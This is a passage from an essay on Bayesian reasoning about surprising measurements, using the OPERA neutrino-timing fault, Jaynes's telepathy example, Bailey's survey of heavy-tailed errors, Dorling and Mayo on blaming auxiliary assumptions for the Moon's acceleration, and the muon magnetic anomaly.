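Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, describe how the collaboration tested this. Surveyors located both ends of the neutrinos' path by satellite, extending the Italian survey underground through a highway tunnel. They measured the distance as 731,278.0 m, with an uncertainty of 20 cm, or 0.7 nanoseconds (ns) of flight time. Identical satellite receivers and caesium atomic clocks kept the two sites on a common time. The Swiss metrology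 institute calibrated them, and its German counterpart checked the time link between the sites with a portable device.

The departure time was harder to establish. CERN made the neutrinos by firing protons at a graphite target in pulses lasting 10,500 ns, and any proton in a pulse could have produced the neutrino that OPERA detected. The team therefore recorded the shape of every pulse that led to a detection and added the shapes together to get the probability that a neutrino had left at each moment of the pulse. They then shifted this curve in time until it best fitted the arrival times of 15,223 neutrinos. This put the neutrinos 57.8 ns ahead of light, with a random error of 7.8 ns and a systematic error of 6 to 8 ns. The combined error in the direction of zero was about 9.3 ns.

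Fitting a curve to such long pulses might have caused the lead. To check this, CERN sent pulses only 3 ns long, 524 ns apart, for two weeks in October and November 2011, so that the team could match each neutrino to its own pulse. Twenty neutrinos gave a lead of 62.1 ± 3.7 ns. Even then, the collaboration called for more work on "still unknown systematic effects" rather than announcing that relativity was false.

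### The connector and the clock

A satellite receiver on the surface sent time signals to the detector through 8.3 km of optical fibre. In 2006 the team measured the delay as 40,996 ns, with an uncertainty of 1 ns, and in 2007 a check with a portable atomic clock gave the same figure. When they measured it again in December 2011, the delay was 73 ns longer. By February they had found that a poorly connected optical cable was letting too little light through. The weaker signal took longer to trigger the electronics underground, so the detector's clock ran 73 ns late and the neutrinos seemed 73 ns early. Once the team reconnected the cable, the delay returned to its old value.

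The other fault worked in the opposite direction, making neutrinos seem late. Between time signals, the detector relied on an oscillator that ran fast by 0.124 parts per million, so it could gain up to 74 ns before its next reset. Together, the two faults shifted the result by about 51 ns.

The team used cosmic rays to find out how long the connector had been loose. Cosmic rays produce muons, some of which travel almost horizontally through the mountain and cross both OPERA and a neighbouring detector, LVD, 160 m away. The difference between the two detectors' recorded times had jumped by about 73 ns around August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011. The fault had therefore affected all the neutrinos in the analysis. The quoted error of 1 ns was probably fair for the 2006 measurement, but it did not cover a later change in the fibre.

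After correction, the lead was 6.5 ns, with a random error of 7.4 ns and a systematic error of about 8 ns. The 20 neutrinos from the short pulses gave a lead of −1.9 ± 3.7 ns. Another detector at Gran Sasso, ICARUS, recorded seven neutrinos from the same short pulses. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) found a lead of 0.3 ns, with a random error of 4.9 ns and a systematic error of 9.0 ns. ICARUS used the same satellite link as OPERA but had its own fibre, which its team had calibrated in December 2011.

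### Relativity with a one per cent chance of a fault

Few physicists gave up relativity in the months before the team found the loose connector, partly because of other observations. In 1987 neutrinos from an exploding star reached the Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA had measured, they would have arrived about four years early. But CERN's neutrinos had more than a thousand times as much energy, so a defender of the OPERA result could suppose that the extra speed grows with energy. The physicists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow argued that neutrinos moving faster than light should lose energy by creating electron-positron pairs. The ICARUS team looked for such pairs and found none. If Cohen and Glashow were right, this limited any excess speed to about a thousandth of OPERA's figure.

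The other reason was the possibility of an unknown fault, which we can represent by changing the error model. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 9.3 ns, the probability density of a 57.8 ns reading under relativity is $1.8 \times 10^{-10}$ per ns. Suppose a rival theory allows neutrinos some other speed and treats every lead between −500 and +500 ns as equally probable. Its density is 1/1,000 per ns throughout that range, so the Bayes factor in its favour is about 5.7 million. Someone who had thought relativity a million times more probable than the rival should now prefer the rival by nearly 6 to 1.

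Now suppose that there is a 1% chance of a fault nobody has listed, and that such a fault could put the reading anywhere in the same range of 1,000 ns. The density under relativity is then a mixture of two distributions:

$$p(x \mid \text{relativity}) = 0.99\,\varphi(x) + 0.01 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000}.$$

At 57.8 ns the first term is still tiny, but the second is $10^{-5}$, so relativity's likelihood rises by a factor of more than 50,000. The rival's likelihood hardly changes, because a fault would only spread its predictions over a range they already cover. The Bayes factor in the rival's favour falls from 5.7 million to 100, and the person who started at a million to one for relativity should still favour it by 10,000 to 1.

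| Lead measured | Misfit with relativity | Bayes factor for the rival, normal errors only | Bayes factor for the rival, with a 1% chance of a fault | Probability of a fault, if relativity is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ns | 0.5 sigma | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03% |
| 28 ns | 3 sigma | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2% |
| 38 ns | 4.1 sigma | 98 | 50 | 50% |
| 57.8 ns | 6.2 sigma | 5.7 million | 100 | 99.998% |
| 100 ns | 10.8 sigma | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | 100 | over 99.999% |

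Up to about 3 sigma, the two error models give almost the same result. Beyond 4 sigma, a fault becomes the more likely explanation for anyone who accepts relativity, and a larger discrepancy adds almost nothing to the case against it.

### A ceiling on what one experiment can prove

The same reasoning applies to any theory. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability of an unlisted fault and $g(x)$ the density with which such a fault would produce the reading $x$. Whatever the rest of the error model looks like, the theory's likelihood is at least $\epsilon\, g(x)$, so the Bayes factor for a rival $H'$ satisfies

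$$B \le \frac{p(x \mid H')}{\epsilon\, g(x)}.$$

If the rival's predictions are spread about as widely as the readings a fault would produce, then $p(x \mid H')$ and $g(x)$ are roughly equal and the limit is $1/\epsilon$. A single experiment with a 1% chance of an unlisted fault can then multiply the odds against a theory by at most about 100, however precise its instruments are. That factor can be larger if the rival predicts the right value in advance. If a theory had predicted a lead of exactly 57.8 ns, the result would have favored it over relativity by about 4,200 to 1.

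Very large odds therefore depend on assuming that faults are almost impossible. Martins calculates that Mercury's orbit favours general relativity over Newton's theory by $10^{445}$ to 1 if errors are normal, so that someone who began by giving Einstein one chance in a million should end with odds of $10^{439}$ in his favour. That factor implies that Newton's theory misses the measured value by about 45 sigma, with a sigma of about 1 arc-second per century. If there is a 1% chance of a fault that could put the measured advance anywhere in a range of 100 arc-seconds, the factor drops to about 4,000. This is more than 100, the inverse of the chance of a fault, because Einstein's theory predicts the right value, but the same person would still favour Newton by more than 200 to 1. Even if the chance of a fault were one in a million, the final odds would be only about 40 to 1 for Einstein.

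Martins also tests the calculation with the fatter-tailed error model from the falling-ball example, and the factor falls to $10^{12}$. He notes that support for general relativity is much more secure today because the theory has also passed many other tests. The factor from each independent test is limited, but the factors multiply.

D'Agostini (2010), in *A defense of Columbo*, reaches a similar limit for reported evidence. A report can support a hypothesis only as strongly as its reliability allows, which depends on how many times more probable the report is if the event happened than if it did not. He suggests that for human beings this ratio can hardly exceed about a million, with perhaps a hundred million or a billion as an outer limit, and that in many practical cases 100 or 1,000 is already generous.

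As with Kaufmann's plates, repeating a measurement with the same apparatus does not raise the limit. The short pulses of autumn 2011 ruled out a mistake in fitting the long ones. But their Bayes factor between fast neutrinos and a fixed delay in the clock was close to 1, because either would have left the lead unchanged.

Agreement among witnesses can even weaken a case. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) consider a police line-up in which a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They suppose that one line-up in a hundred is so badly run that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, three unanimous witnesses make guilt about 94% probable, but ten make it only 59% probable. Witnesses at a well-run line-up often fail to pick a guilty suspect,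 so ten who all pick the same person suggest that the line-up was badly run. The probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many unanimous witnesses there are. The calculation assumes that a bad line-up affects every witness, as OPERA's loose connector affected every neutrino measurement.

### How an extreme result revives a neglected explanation

Before September 2011 a physicist might reasonably have ignored the 1% chance of a hidden fault in OPERA's timing. Afterwards, anyone who still believed relativity had to think a fault was almost certain, even with no idea what it was. Jaynes described this kind of reversal in his textbook, using an experiment on telepathy.

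A 1954 report said that Mrs Gloria Stewart guessed 37,100 cards, each with a one in five chance of being right, and got 9,410 correct. Chance predicts 7,420 correct guesses with a standard deviation of 77, so her score was 25.8 sigma too high. Jaynes (2003) points out in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers* that if chance and telepathy are the only explanations considered, the probability of telepathy begins with more than a hundred nines. His own prior probability for telepathy was about one in 10 billion, which is not nearly small enough to keep telepathy improbable given this evidence.

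Jaynes still did not believe it, because the report could have come about in other ways. Someone might have made mistakes in the records, Mrs Stewart might have used a small mirror, or the experimenters might have left out her bad days or invented the data. He calls all of these "deception", whether anyone intended them or not. Each could produce 9,410 correct guesses about as easily as telepathy could, so the data cannot make telepathy more probable relative to them. If deception had a prior probability of one in 10,000, for example, it would be a million times more probable than telepathy both before and after the experiment. The data eliminate chance, which had been the leading explanation, and almost all of its probability passes to deception. Jaynes adds that later investigations supported deception as the explanation.

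Jaynes concludes that the less likely a reported marvel is under ordinary assumptions, the more a sceptic suspects the report. Pierre-Simon Laplace had made the same point about accounts of miracles two centuries earlier.

The reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. In Laplace's youth, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore because such events seemed absurd to anyone who knew mechanics. Their doubts were reasonable given what they knew, but they changed their minds after a fall at L'Aigle in France in 1803 left fragments that scientists could examine.

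### How often quoted errors fail

Past measurements give some support for the 1% used above. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from physics, medicine and comparisons between laboratories. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by their combined quoted error.

| Kind of measurement | Pairs that differ by more than 5 sigma | Degrees of freedom of the best-fitting t-distribution |
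|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 12% | 1.6 |
| Fundamental physical constants | 7.8% | 1.8 |
| Nuclear physics | 3.3% | 2.0 |
| Particle physics | 2.4% | 2.8 |
| Medical research | 2.0% | 3.3 |
| Normal errors, correctly estimated | 0.00006% | infinite |

Two measurements can disagree because either one is wrong, so the figure for particle physics suggests that a little over 1% of individual results are badly wrong. That is close to the 1% chance of a fault assumed for OPERA.

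The last column describes the shape of the tails. In a t-distribution, often called Student's t, the density at $z$ units of width from the centre is proportional to

$$\left(1 + \frac{z^2}{\nu}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2},$$

where $\nu$ is the number of degrees of freedom. For very large $\nu$ this becomes the normal curve. For small $\nu$ the tails are heavy, which means that the density falls only as a power of the distance. With 2.4 degrees of freedom, doubling a large misfit makes it about ten times less probable. With normal errors, going from 6.2 sigma to 12.4 makes it about $10^{25}$ times less probable.

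A t-distribution can arise when each error is normal but its true sigma is unknown. Averaging over the possible sigmas, most of them near the quoted one and a few far larger, produces the heavy tails. Bailey connects this with how researchers look for faults. They repeat a measurement under different conditions and investigate if the results disagree by more than they expected. They are more likely to find large faults than small ones, but they miss a fault of any size if it stays the same in every check. Independent checks are hard to arrange because measurements in the same laboratory tend to share people, equipment or methods. Having few effective checks leads to a small $\nu$.

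OPERA's own checks could not reveal a delay that stayed at 73 ns throughout, because they only compared neutrinos recorded by day with those recorded at night, summer with spring and autumn, and strong pulses with weak ones. Bailey describes similar faults at leading laboratories. In 1996 a team at the German metrology institute published a value for the strength of gravity that was 50 sigma from the accepted one, and took eight years to find the mistaken assumption behind it. At the American metrology institute, a ring that held samples in place slipped slowly over 35 years and distorted several measurements of radioactive decay.

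Bailey also considers simpler explanations for the heavy tails and rejects them. Old, crude data are not responsible, because the comparisons between laboratories have the heaviest tails and are mostly recent. If researchers underestimated their errors by a constant factor, the distribution would be wider but still normal. Selective publication could not produce the tails either, since it would take millions of unpublished studies to yield one false 5-sigma result from normal errors.

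The fatter-tailed error model used for the falling ball, with ten degrees of freedom, is optimistic for most of science. Bailey found tails that light when six leading national laboratories compared physical standards such as mass and length. When the same laboratories measured chemical samples, such as the mercury in salmon, the errors had about 2 degrees of freedom, which means much fatter tails. For OPERA's reading, the model with ten degrees of freedom gives the rival theory a Bayes factor of about 350. Bailey's estimated distribution for single results in particle physics, with 2.4 degrees of freedom, gives it a factor of only 4.

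These rates are averages over many experiments, and a careful team's rate might be lower. But the survey can understate the problem. It detects a fault only when two measurements disagree, so it misses any fault they share. Researchers also tend to re-examine surprising results before publishing them, which removes some outliers from the record. Bailey mentions that the 6-sigma claim for fast neutrinos was never formally published.

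### Can a fault excuse any theory?

If allowing for a 1% chance of an unidentified fault can save relativity from a 6-sigma misfit, it seems able to save any theory from any misfit, because the theory's defenders never have to say what went wrong. A believer in a flat Earth could explain away every measurement this way.

The protection fails when independent experiments agree. Suppose that ICARUS had also measured a lead of 58 ns, with entirely separate equipment. Explaining both results under relativity would require two unrelated faults that happened to produce the same lead. The rival theory, with the size of the lead estimated from OPERA's result, would predict the ICARUS reading to within about 14 ns. The second experiment would favour the rival by about 2,900 to 1, compared with 100 to 1 for the first, and together they would favour it by nearly 300,000 to 1. A third independent experiment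 that agreed, and was as precise as ICARUS, would raise the factor to about 900 million, enough to overturn prior odds of a million to one in favour of relativity.

This works only if the experiments are independent. ICARUS shared the beam, CERN's timing equipment and the satellite link with OPERA. Suppose the shared parts had a one in 1,000 chance of a fault, and that such a fault could have put the lead anywhere in the same range of 1,000 ns. The factor for the rival could not then have exceeded about 1,000, however many detectors at Gran Sasso agreed, because the fault would have given them all the same false lead. Testing the whole chain would have required another beam and another laboratory. An American experiment, MINOS, had already timed neutrinos over 735 km. It found an excess speed of 5.1 ± 2.9 parts in 100,000, which agreed with OPERA's 2.4 but was also within 1.8 sigma of zero,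 so it could not distinguish OPERA's speed from the speed of light.

Independent checks also let someone with a true but surprising result overcome suspicion. Jaynes says that when he and his student Larry Bretthorst announced a method for analysing magnetic resonance signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude, readers found it easier to believe that the two were charlatans than that the method worked. Jaynes and Bretthorst won acceptance by giving away their computer programs, so that doubters could try the method on their own data.

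For OPERA, by contrast, the independent checks did not confirm the faster-than-light result. CERN provided another run of short pulses from 10 to 24 May 2012, after the team had repaired the connector and improved the clock. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, analysed the new data in four ways, using two parts of the detector, one of which had its own new timing system. A separate system installed by CERN monitored the delay in the fibre and the frequency of the oscillator. The neutrinos arrived 0.6 ns earlier than light would have, with a random error of 0.4 ns and a systematic error of 3.0 ns.

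If relativity is true and the chance of an unlisted fault in this run was again 1%, a reading so close to zero reduces that chance to less than 0.01%, because a fault that could put the reading anywhere in a range of 1,000 ns would rarely put it so near zero. The reading also favours relativity over the rival theory by nearly 130 to 1. A fault of one or two nanoseconds could still be present, since it would leave the reading close to the prediction.

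Physicists look harder for faults in results they don't expect. The connector had been loose for more than three years when the team found it, and they were looking because their result contradicted relativity. If the neutrinos had really been about 51 ns late, the two faults would have made the lead look close to zero, and the team would have had much less reason to check the fibre again. Bailey finds a trace of this habit in his data, where physics measurements published close together in time agree better than those published further apart. This suggests that expectations or shared methods influence the results. The May 2012 run is stronger evidence for relativity than the corrected 2011 figures, partly because the team improved and calibrated the timing for that run instead of checking the equipment only after an unwelcome result.

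## The Moon's acceleration: which assumption takes the blame

One of the faults in OPERA's timing was a clock that ran slightly fast. Nineteenth-century astronomers also attributed a mismatch, between theory and the Moon's observed acceleration, to their clock, which was the Earth's rotation, but they had no better clock to check it against.

In 1695 Edmond Halley concluded from comparisons with ancient eclipses that the Moon's average speed around the Earth had increased slightly. Astronomers describe this acceleration with a single number, in arc-seconds. If the number is 10, then after one century the Moon is 10 arc-seconds ahead of where a constant speed would have put it. It is 40 arc-seconds ahead after two centuries and 4,000, or more than a degree, after twenty.

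In 1787 Laplace derived the acceleration from Newton's theory. The other planets are slowly making the Earth's orbit rounder. The Sun's pull weakens the Earth's hold on the Moon, but this effect decreases on average as the orbit becomes rounder, so the Moon comes closer and moves faster. The theory gave about 10 arc-seconds, which agreed with the eclipses. *Adams*, a biographical chapter by the astronomer Robert Ball, calls this "a great scientific triumph" and adds that without it astronomers would have seriously doubted the law of gravitation. Nobody questioned Laplace's work for about fifty years.

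In 1853 John Couch Adams, who had predicted Neptune, showed in *On the Secular Variation of the Moon's Mean Motion* that Laplace's explanation was "essentially incomplete". Laplace had assumed that the Sun's pull along the Moon's path has no lasting effect, because it adds speed between half moon and new moon and removes the same amount by the next half moon. But the Earth's orbit keeps changing, so the forces on the two sides of new moon are not quite equal, and a small change in speed remains each month. Adams's first correction lowered the predicted figure by 1.66 arc-seconds, and he expected the complete correction to be similar. But the predicted figure eventually fell to 6.18, according to *On the value of the secular acceleration of the mean longitude* (1919). Peter Andreas Hansen had needed more than 12 to match the eclipses. Arthur Cayley checked Adams's mathematics by a new method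 in *On the Secular Acceleration of the Moon's Mean Motion* (1862) and confirmed his result.

About half of the acceleration was now unexplained, but astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that nothing disturbs the Earth's rotation. They measured time by that rotation, so if the day is getting longer, the Moon travels further in each day even at a constant speed. If nothing else is involved, the missing 6 arc-seconds require the day to lengthen by about 0.6 milliseconds per century. Over 2,000 years, this would put the Earth more than an hour behind a perfect clock. The tides could lengthen the day, because friction from the moving water slows the Earth's spin. Ball's *Adams* explains the Moon's acceleration by two causes, Laplace's effect and the lengthening day.

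Dorling, who defended Dicke's argument about Mercury, calls this episode an "almost perfect controlled experiment". Scientists compared the same observations with the same theory twice, and only the mathematics had changed. They treated the agreement as striking evidence for Newton and the disagreement as a minor embarrassment. Dorling set out to show that treating them differently was rational.

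### Duhem on exact values and groups of assumptions

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had explained in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) why a failed prediction leaves scientists with a choice. He also points out, in the French text, *La structure de la théorie physique*, that lengths of 1 cm, 0.999 cm and 1.002 cm are different for a mathematician but the same for someone whose instruments cannot detect differences below a tenth of a millimetre. One reading therefore fits infinitely many exact values.

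The same is true of the starting conditions. Duhem's example is a formula that gives the melting point of ice at any pressure. If a gauge reads 10 atmospheres and is accurate to within a twentieth of an atmosphere, the physicist has to apply the formula to every pressure from 9.95 to 10.05, which gives a range of melting points. If the thermometer cannot distinguish these melting points, the theory predicts one observable result. If it can, the formula no longer gives a definite prediction for that experiment, and the physicist needs a better pressure gauge. The melting point falls by about 0.0075 degrees per atmosphere, so this gauge is good enough for a thermometer that reads to a hundredth of a degree, but a gauge that cannot distinguish pressures less than ten atmospheres apart would not be.

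Duhem's ranges have definite edges, like Simpson's error model, so a reading outside them contradicts the prediction. But the prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, which is Duhem's second point. His main example in *Physical Theory and Experiment* is Otto Wiener's test of Franz Neumann's hypothesis about the direction in which polarized light vibrates. Wiener showed that the hypothesis implied a pattern of light and dark bands, and the bands did not appear. But he had also assumed, in deriving the bands, that the brightness of light depends on the kinetic energy of its vibrations. Henri Poincaré pointed out that Neumann's hypothesis is consistent with the result if brightness depends on the potential energy instead.

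Duhem compares a physicist whose prediction has failed to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient from symptoms that affect the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel.

Duhem claimed only that the blame is ambiguous, not that scientists can always save any theory they like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* attributes that stronger claim to the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Duhem thought that a timid scientist, who adds corrections to protect the basic hypotheses, and a bold one, who replaces them, could each be satisfied if the result fitted the experiment. Gillies, in *Philosophy of Science in the Twentieth Century*, doubts that the thesis covers all of physics. Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses, for example, needs little help from other theories before observed positions can contradict it.

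The Moon's acceleration clearly illustrates Duhem's thesis, because Newton's theory gives the wrong figure only if the Earth rotates steadily. An astronomer could logically give up either the theory or the assumption of steady rotation. Dorling uses probabilities to work out which of the two should lose more credibility.

### How the probabilities divide the blame

Let T be Newton's theory, as applied to the Moon and planets, and let H be the auxiliary assumption that nothing disturbs the Earth's rotation enough to matter. Dorling takes this to mean that tides, winds, the growth of mountains and similar influences together contribute less than about 10% of the observed acceleration. He gives T a prior probability of 0.9 and H 0.6, his guesses at what a typical astronomer of the time would have thought, and assumes the two are independent.

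E is the observed acceleration, specified by its sign and by its size to within about 10%. If T and H are both true, the probability of E is 0. If something disturbs the Earth's rotation, it could produce an apparent acceleration or deceleration of almost any size. Dorling gives E a probability of 1 in 20 in that case, whether or not Newton was right about gravity.

The remaining possibility is that the Earth rotates steadily and some other theory of gravity explains E. Most of the serious rivals to Newton's theory had equations that work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so they predicted no lasting acceleration beyond Laplace's effect. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel did predict one, but it was far too large unless gravity travelled enormously faster than light. Dorling estimates that 2% of the probability of all the rivals, including unknown ones, belonged to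 theories that could produce roughly the right kind of effect. These would have a 1 in 20 chance of matching its size, so the probability of E in this case is 1 in 1,000.

| Combination | Prior probability | Probability of E | Product | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, H true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, H false | 0.36 | 1/20 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| T false, H true | 0.06 | 1/1,000 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
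| T false, H false | 0.04 | 1/20 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

Each posterior is the product in its row divided by the sum of the products, 0.02006. Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to 0.897, while the steady Earth falls from 0.6 to 0.003. Writing $O$ for odds, $O'$ for odds after the evidence, and $r$ for the share of the rivals that could produce the effect, Dorling's general formulas are

$$O'(T) = \frac{O(T)}{1 + r\,O(H)}, \qquad O'(H) = r\,P(\text{not } T)\,O(H).$$

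With $r$ = 0.02, the odds on T fall from 9 to 8.7 and the odds on H from 1.5 to 0.003.

The 1 in 20 does not appear in these formulas because it multiplies every nonzero product in the table, so it cancels when we divide by the sum. If the observations had been ten times as precise, each surviving explanation would have been a tenth as likely to match them, and the posteriors would have been the same. Dorling had thought that the precision of physics was partly responsible for the result, and was surprised to find that it wasn't.

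Newton's theory therefore survives here because H was never very certain and the rival theories could not explain E either, not because of measurement error. Dorling sets the probability in the first row to exactly zero, so E strictly falsifies the combination of T and H. A realistic error model would replace the zero with a tiny number.

Precision does matter when a prediction succeeds. If Laplace's calculation had been right, T and H together would have predicted E with probability 1, while every other combination would still have matched E only by chance. The table compares the two outcomes, using Dorling's other numbers for both.

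| Chance of matching E by luck | Odds on T multiplied by, if the prediction agrees | Odds on T multiplied by, if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3.9 | 0.97 |
| 1/20 | 30 | 0.97 |
| 1/200 | 290 | 0.97 |

The astronomers' uneven reaction was therefore reasonable, given these priors. Agreement to within 10% multiplied the odds of Newton's theory by 30, and the loss of that agreement reduced its original odds by 3%.

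### When a rival can explain the result

H takes the blame even if it starts out more probable than T. When Dorling reverses the priors, giving the steady Earth (H) 0.9 and Newton's theory (T) 0.6, H still falls to 0.07, while T falls only to 0.56. The result changes if rivals to T can explain E.

| Rivals to T | T before | H before | T after | H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% could produce the effect | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
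| 2% could produce the effect | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 2% could produce the effect | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| All could produce the effect | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| All could produce the effect | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| All predict exactly E | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

When all the rivals could produce the effect, the less probable assumption takes more of the blame, as most people would expect. In the last row, the rivals no longer need luck to match the size of the effect, so greater precision counts against T. If the chance of a lucky match is 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 20, the probability of T falls to 0.03. Mercury's orbit after 1915 resembled this case, since Einstein's theory predicted the missing 43 arc-seconds.

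Dorling thinks this explains why it is usually unreasonable to protect a theory in the social sciences. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, but they rose. A defender can blame an auxiliary assumption, such as that trade unions are weak, but nearly every rival theory had predicted that living standards would rise. Dorling makes this comparison briefly and gives no numbers for it.

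In the second row, the fall from 0.9 to 0.75 cuts the odds on Newton's theory from 9:1 to 3:1. Dorling considers priors for H up to about 0.99, and beyond that the result gets much worse for Newton's theory. An astronomer who gave the steady Earth a prior of 0.999 should have reduced the probability of Newton's theory to 0.30.

### Wrong by a factor of two

A failed prediction can even raise the probability of a theory. One theory of magnetism held that tiny electric currents circulate inside a magnet. Einstein and the Dutch physicist Wander de Haas tested it by hanging an iron rod inside a coil and reversing the rod's magnetization. If the circulating charges reverse direction, the rod has to turn slightly to compensate. It turned, but only half as much as the theory predicted. Dorling says Einstein and de Haas found this discrepancy, but they reported in 1915 that their result agreed with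 the theory. Later experimenters found the factor of two.

Here T is the theory of circulating currents, and H is the assumption that no unknown cause interferes. Physicists could find no error in the simple calculation and no outside influence that would halve the effect, so Dorling gives H odds of at least 1,000 to 1. He argues that T still gained support, because without circulating charges there was hardly any reason for the rod to turn. Suppose the probability of such a result was 1 in 100,000 without circulating charges, and nearly 1 with both the charges and the unknown cause. The odds on T then rise by a factor of about 100. An exactly correct prediction would have raised them by a factor of about 100,000.

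The argument depends on how unlikely the rod's movement would otherwise have been. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the gain disappears. Dorling also defines T loosely. Physicists later traced most of iron's magnetism to the spin of electrons, which produces twice as much magnetism as an orbiting charge for the same amount of rotation. The experiment was good evidence that magnetism involves rotation, but circulating currents were mostly the wrong explanation.

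### Can the same method justify any verdict?

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, calls Dorling's calculation a homework problem in which the philosopher is given a verdict that scientists reached and has to find probabilities that lead to it. If we exchange T and H throughout the calculation's assumptions, the same arithmetic would lead us to reject Newton's theory and keep the assumption that the Earth rotates steadily. According to Mayo, Duhem's problem is to find out which assumption is actually wrong, and stating someone's beliefs in numbers doesn't help with that.

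She also objects to the numbers. A prior of 0.9 for Newton leaves only 0.1 for all other theories, including those nobody has thought of. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote that to estimate how well unknown theories would explain E, "we would have to predict the future course of the history of science". Scientists had also known about the Moon's acceleration for generations, so they have to imagine what odds they would have given without that knowledge.

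Bayesians reply that the result holds for a wide range of priors, which answers part of the objection. Swapping only the priors in Dorling's example, 0.6 and 0.9, does not reverse the verdict. To reverse it, one must also believe that a disturbed Earth could hardly produce the effect while most rivals to Newton's theory could. Astronomers could argue about that claim by working out what tides or rival laws of gravity would do. The estimate for unknown theories matters less than it seems to. Even if half of the rivals could produce the effect, instead of 2%, Newton's theory would still have a probability of 0.84.

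Mayo also objects that the verdict on an auxiliary assumption should not depend on anyone's opinion of the theory. Here it hardly does. Someone who initially gave Newton's theory a probability of only 0.1 would end up giving the steady Earth a probability of 0.03, because the other theories explain E as poorly as Newton's does if the Earth rotates steadily.

The reply is much weaker for the fall in the probability of H to 0.003. Mayo distinguishes between having positive grounds to blame an auxiliary assumption and being unable to rule out that it is at fault. She thinks the Moon's acceleration justified concluding only that the assumption might be at fault. In her view, the claim that tidal friction caused the discrepancy would have to pass a severe test of its own.

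Dorling's table gives the stronger conclusion only because it considers just two assumptions that could be wrong. The observed figure could also have been wrong. *On the mean motion of the moon*, in the American Journal of Science, questions whether Herodotus's "extremely obscure account" of one famous darkness refers to an eclipse, and treats nineteen lunar eclipses recorded by Ptolemy as more reliable. The 1919 paper that gives the theoretical value of 6.18 argues that this value fits the early solar eclipses as well as Hansen's does. If there was a 20% chance that the observed figure was badly wrong, and such an error had the same 1 in 20 chance of producing E, then with Dorling's other numbers unchanged, the final probability of Newton's theory is 0.898, almost the same as before. But the final probability of the steady Earth is 0.23, nearly eighty times Dorling's figure.

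The calculation therefore explains convincingly why astronomers could keep Newton's theory, but it doesn't convincingly show that the Earth's rotation was to blame. Considering more auxiliary assumptions divides the blame among them without shifting it to Newton's theory. Mayo says that scientists find the faulty assumption by investigating each one separately, and astronomers eventually settled this case that way. If the Earth's rotation is slowing, everything that astronomers time by it should seem to run ahead in proportion to its speed across the sky. In 1939 the Astronomer Royal, Harold Spencer Jones, found discrepancies of this kind in the motions of the Sun, Mercury and Venus as well as the Moon. A Bayesian can include this evidence too, and it would have lowered the probability of a steady rotation far more securely than evidence from the Moon alone could.

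The tides may not explain all of the slowing. In a review submitted in 1971, Morrison, of the Royal Greenwich Observatory, found that tidal forces alone do not fully account for any of astronomers' estimates. Dorling's H also covers the atmosphere and changes in the Earth's crust, so this finding doesn't restore H. But it does mean astronomers could be confident that something disturbs the Earth's rotation while disagreeing about what it was.

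## The muon's magnetism: when the prediction itself is uncertain

Laplace's figure for the Moon's acceleration was wrong because his calculation left something out, and nobody noticed for decades. Physicists now attach an error to a calculation much as they do to a measurement, so a theory that implies one exact value can still give an uncertain prediction. The magnetism of the muon, an unstable particle like the electron but 207 times heavier, shows how much that error can matter. The measured value was about 5 sigma from the predicted one in 2023 but less than 1 sigma away in 2025, although the measurement had hardly changed.

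The prediction comes from the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and forces except gravity. It is a quantum theory, so it gives only probabilities for when a particular muon will decay, but it implies a single number for the strength of the muon's magnetism, just as Einstein's theory does for Mercury's orbit. Physicists express this strength as a quantity $g$, which is exactly 2 in Paul Dirac's theory of 1928. Other particles continually appear and vanish around the muon and raise $g$ slightly. The muon's magnetic anomaly, $a = (g-2)/2$, is half the excess over 2.

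In 1948 Julian Schwinger calculated the largest part of the anomaly as $\alpha/2\pi$, or 0.0011614, where $\alpha$ measures the strength of electromagnetism. The measured anomaly is 0.0011659. All kinds of particles contribute to the remainder, including any undiscovered ones, so a gap between measurement and prediction could be the first sign of a new particle. In most theories the muon's anomaly is about 43,000 times more sensitive to heavy new particles than the electron's.

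Physicists cannot calculate the Standard Model's prediction exactly, because it depends on measured quantities such as $\alpha$ and on effects they can only approximate. The prediction therefore has its own standard deviation, which combines with the measurement error just as the uncertainty in the falling ball's height combined with the stopwatch error.

### From 5 sigma to less than 1

Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, measured the anomaly by storing muons in a magnetic ring with a radius of 7.1 m. A muon's magnetic axis turns slightly faster than its direction of travel, and the difference between the two rates is proportional to $a$. When the muons decay, the number of high-energy positrons (the electron's antiparticles) that reach the detectors rises and falls at a rate equal to this difference. To stop expectations from influencing the result, people outside the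 team changed the frequency of the experiment's clock by a secret amount. In the first analysis, this could shift the measured anomaly by up to 25 parts per million, more than ten times the gap under investigation. The team learned the true frequency only after finishing its analysis.

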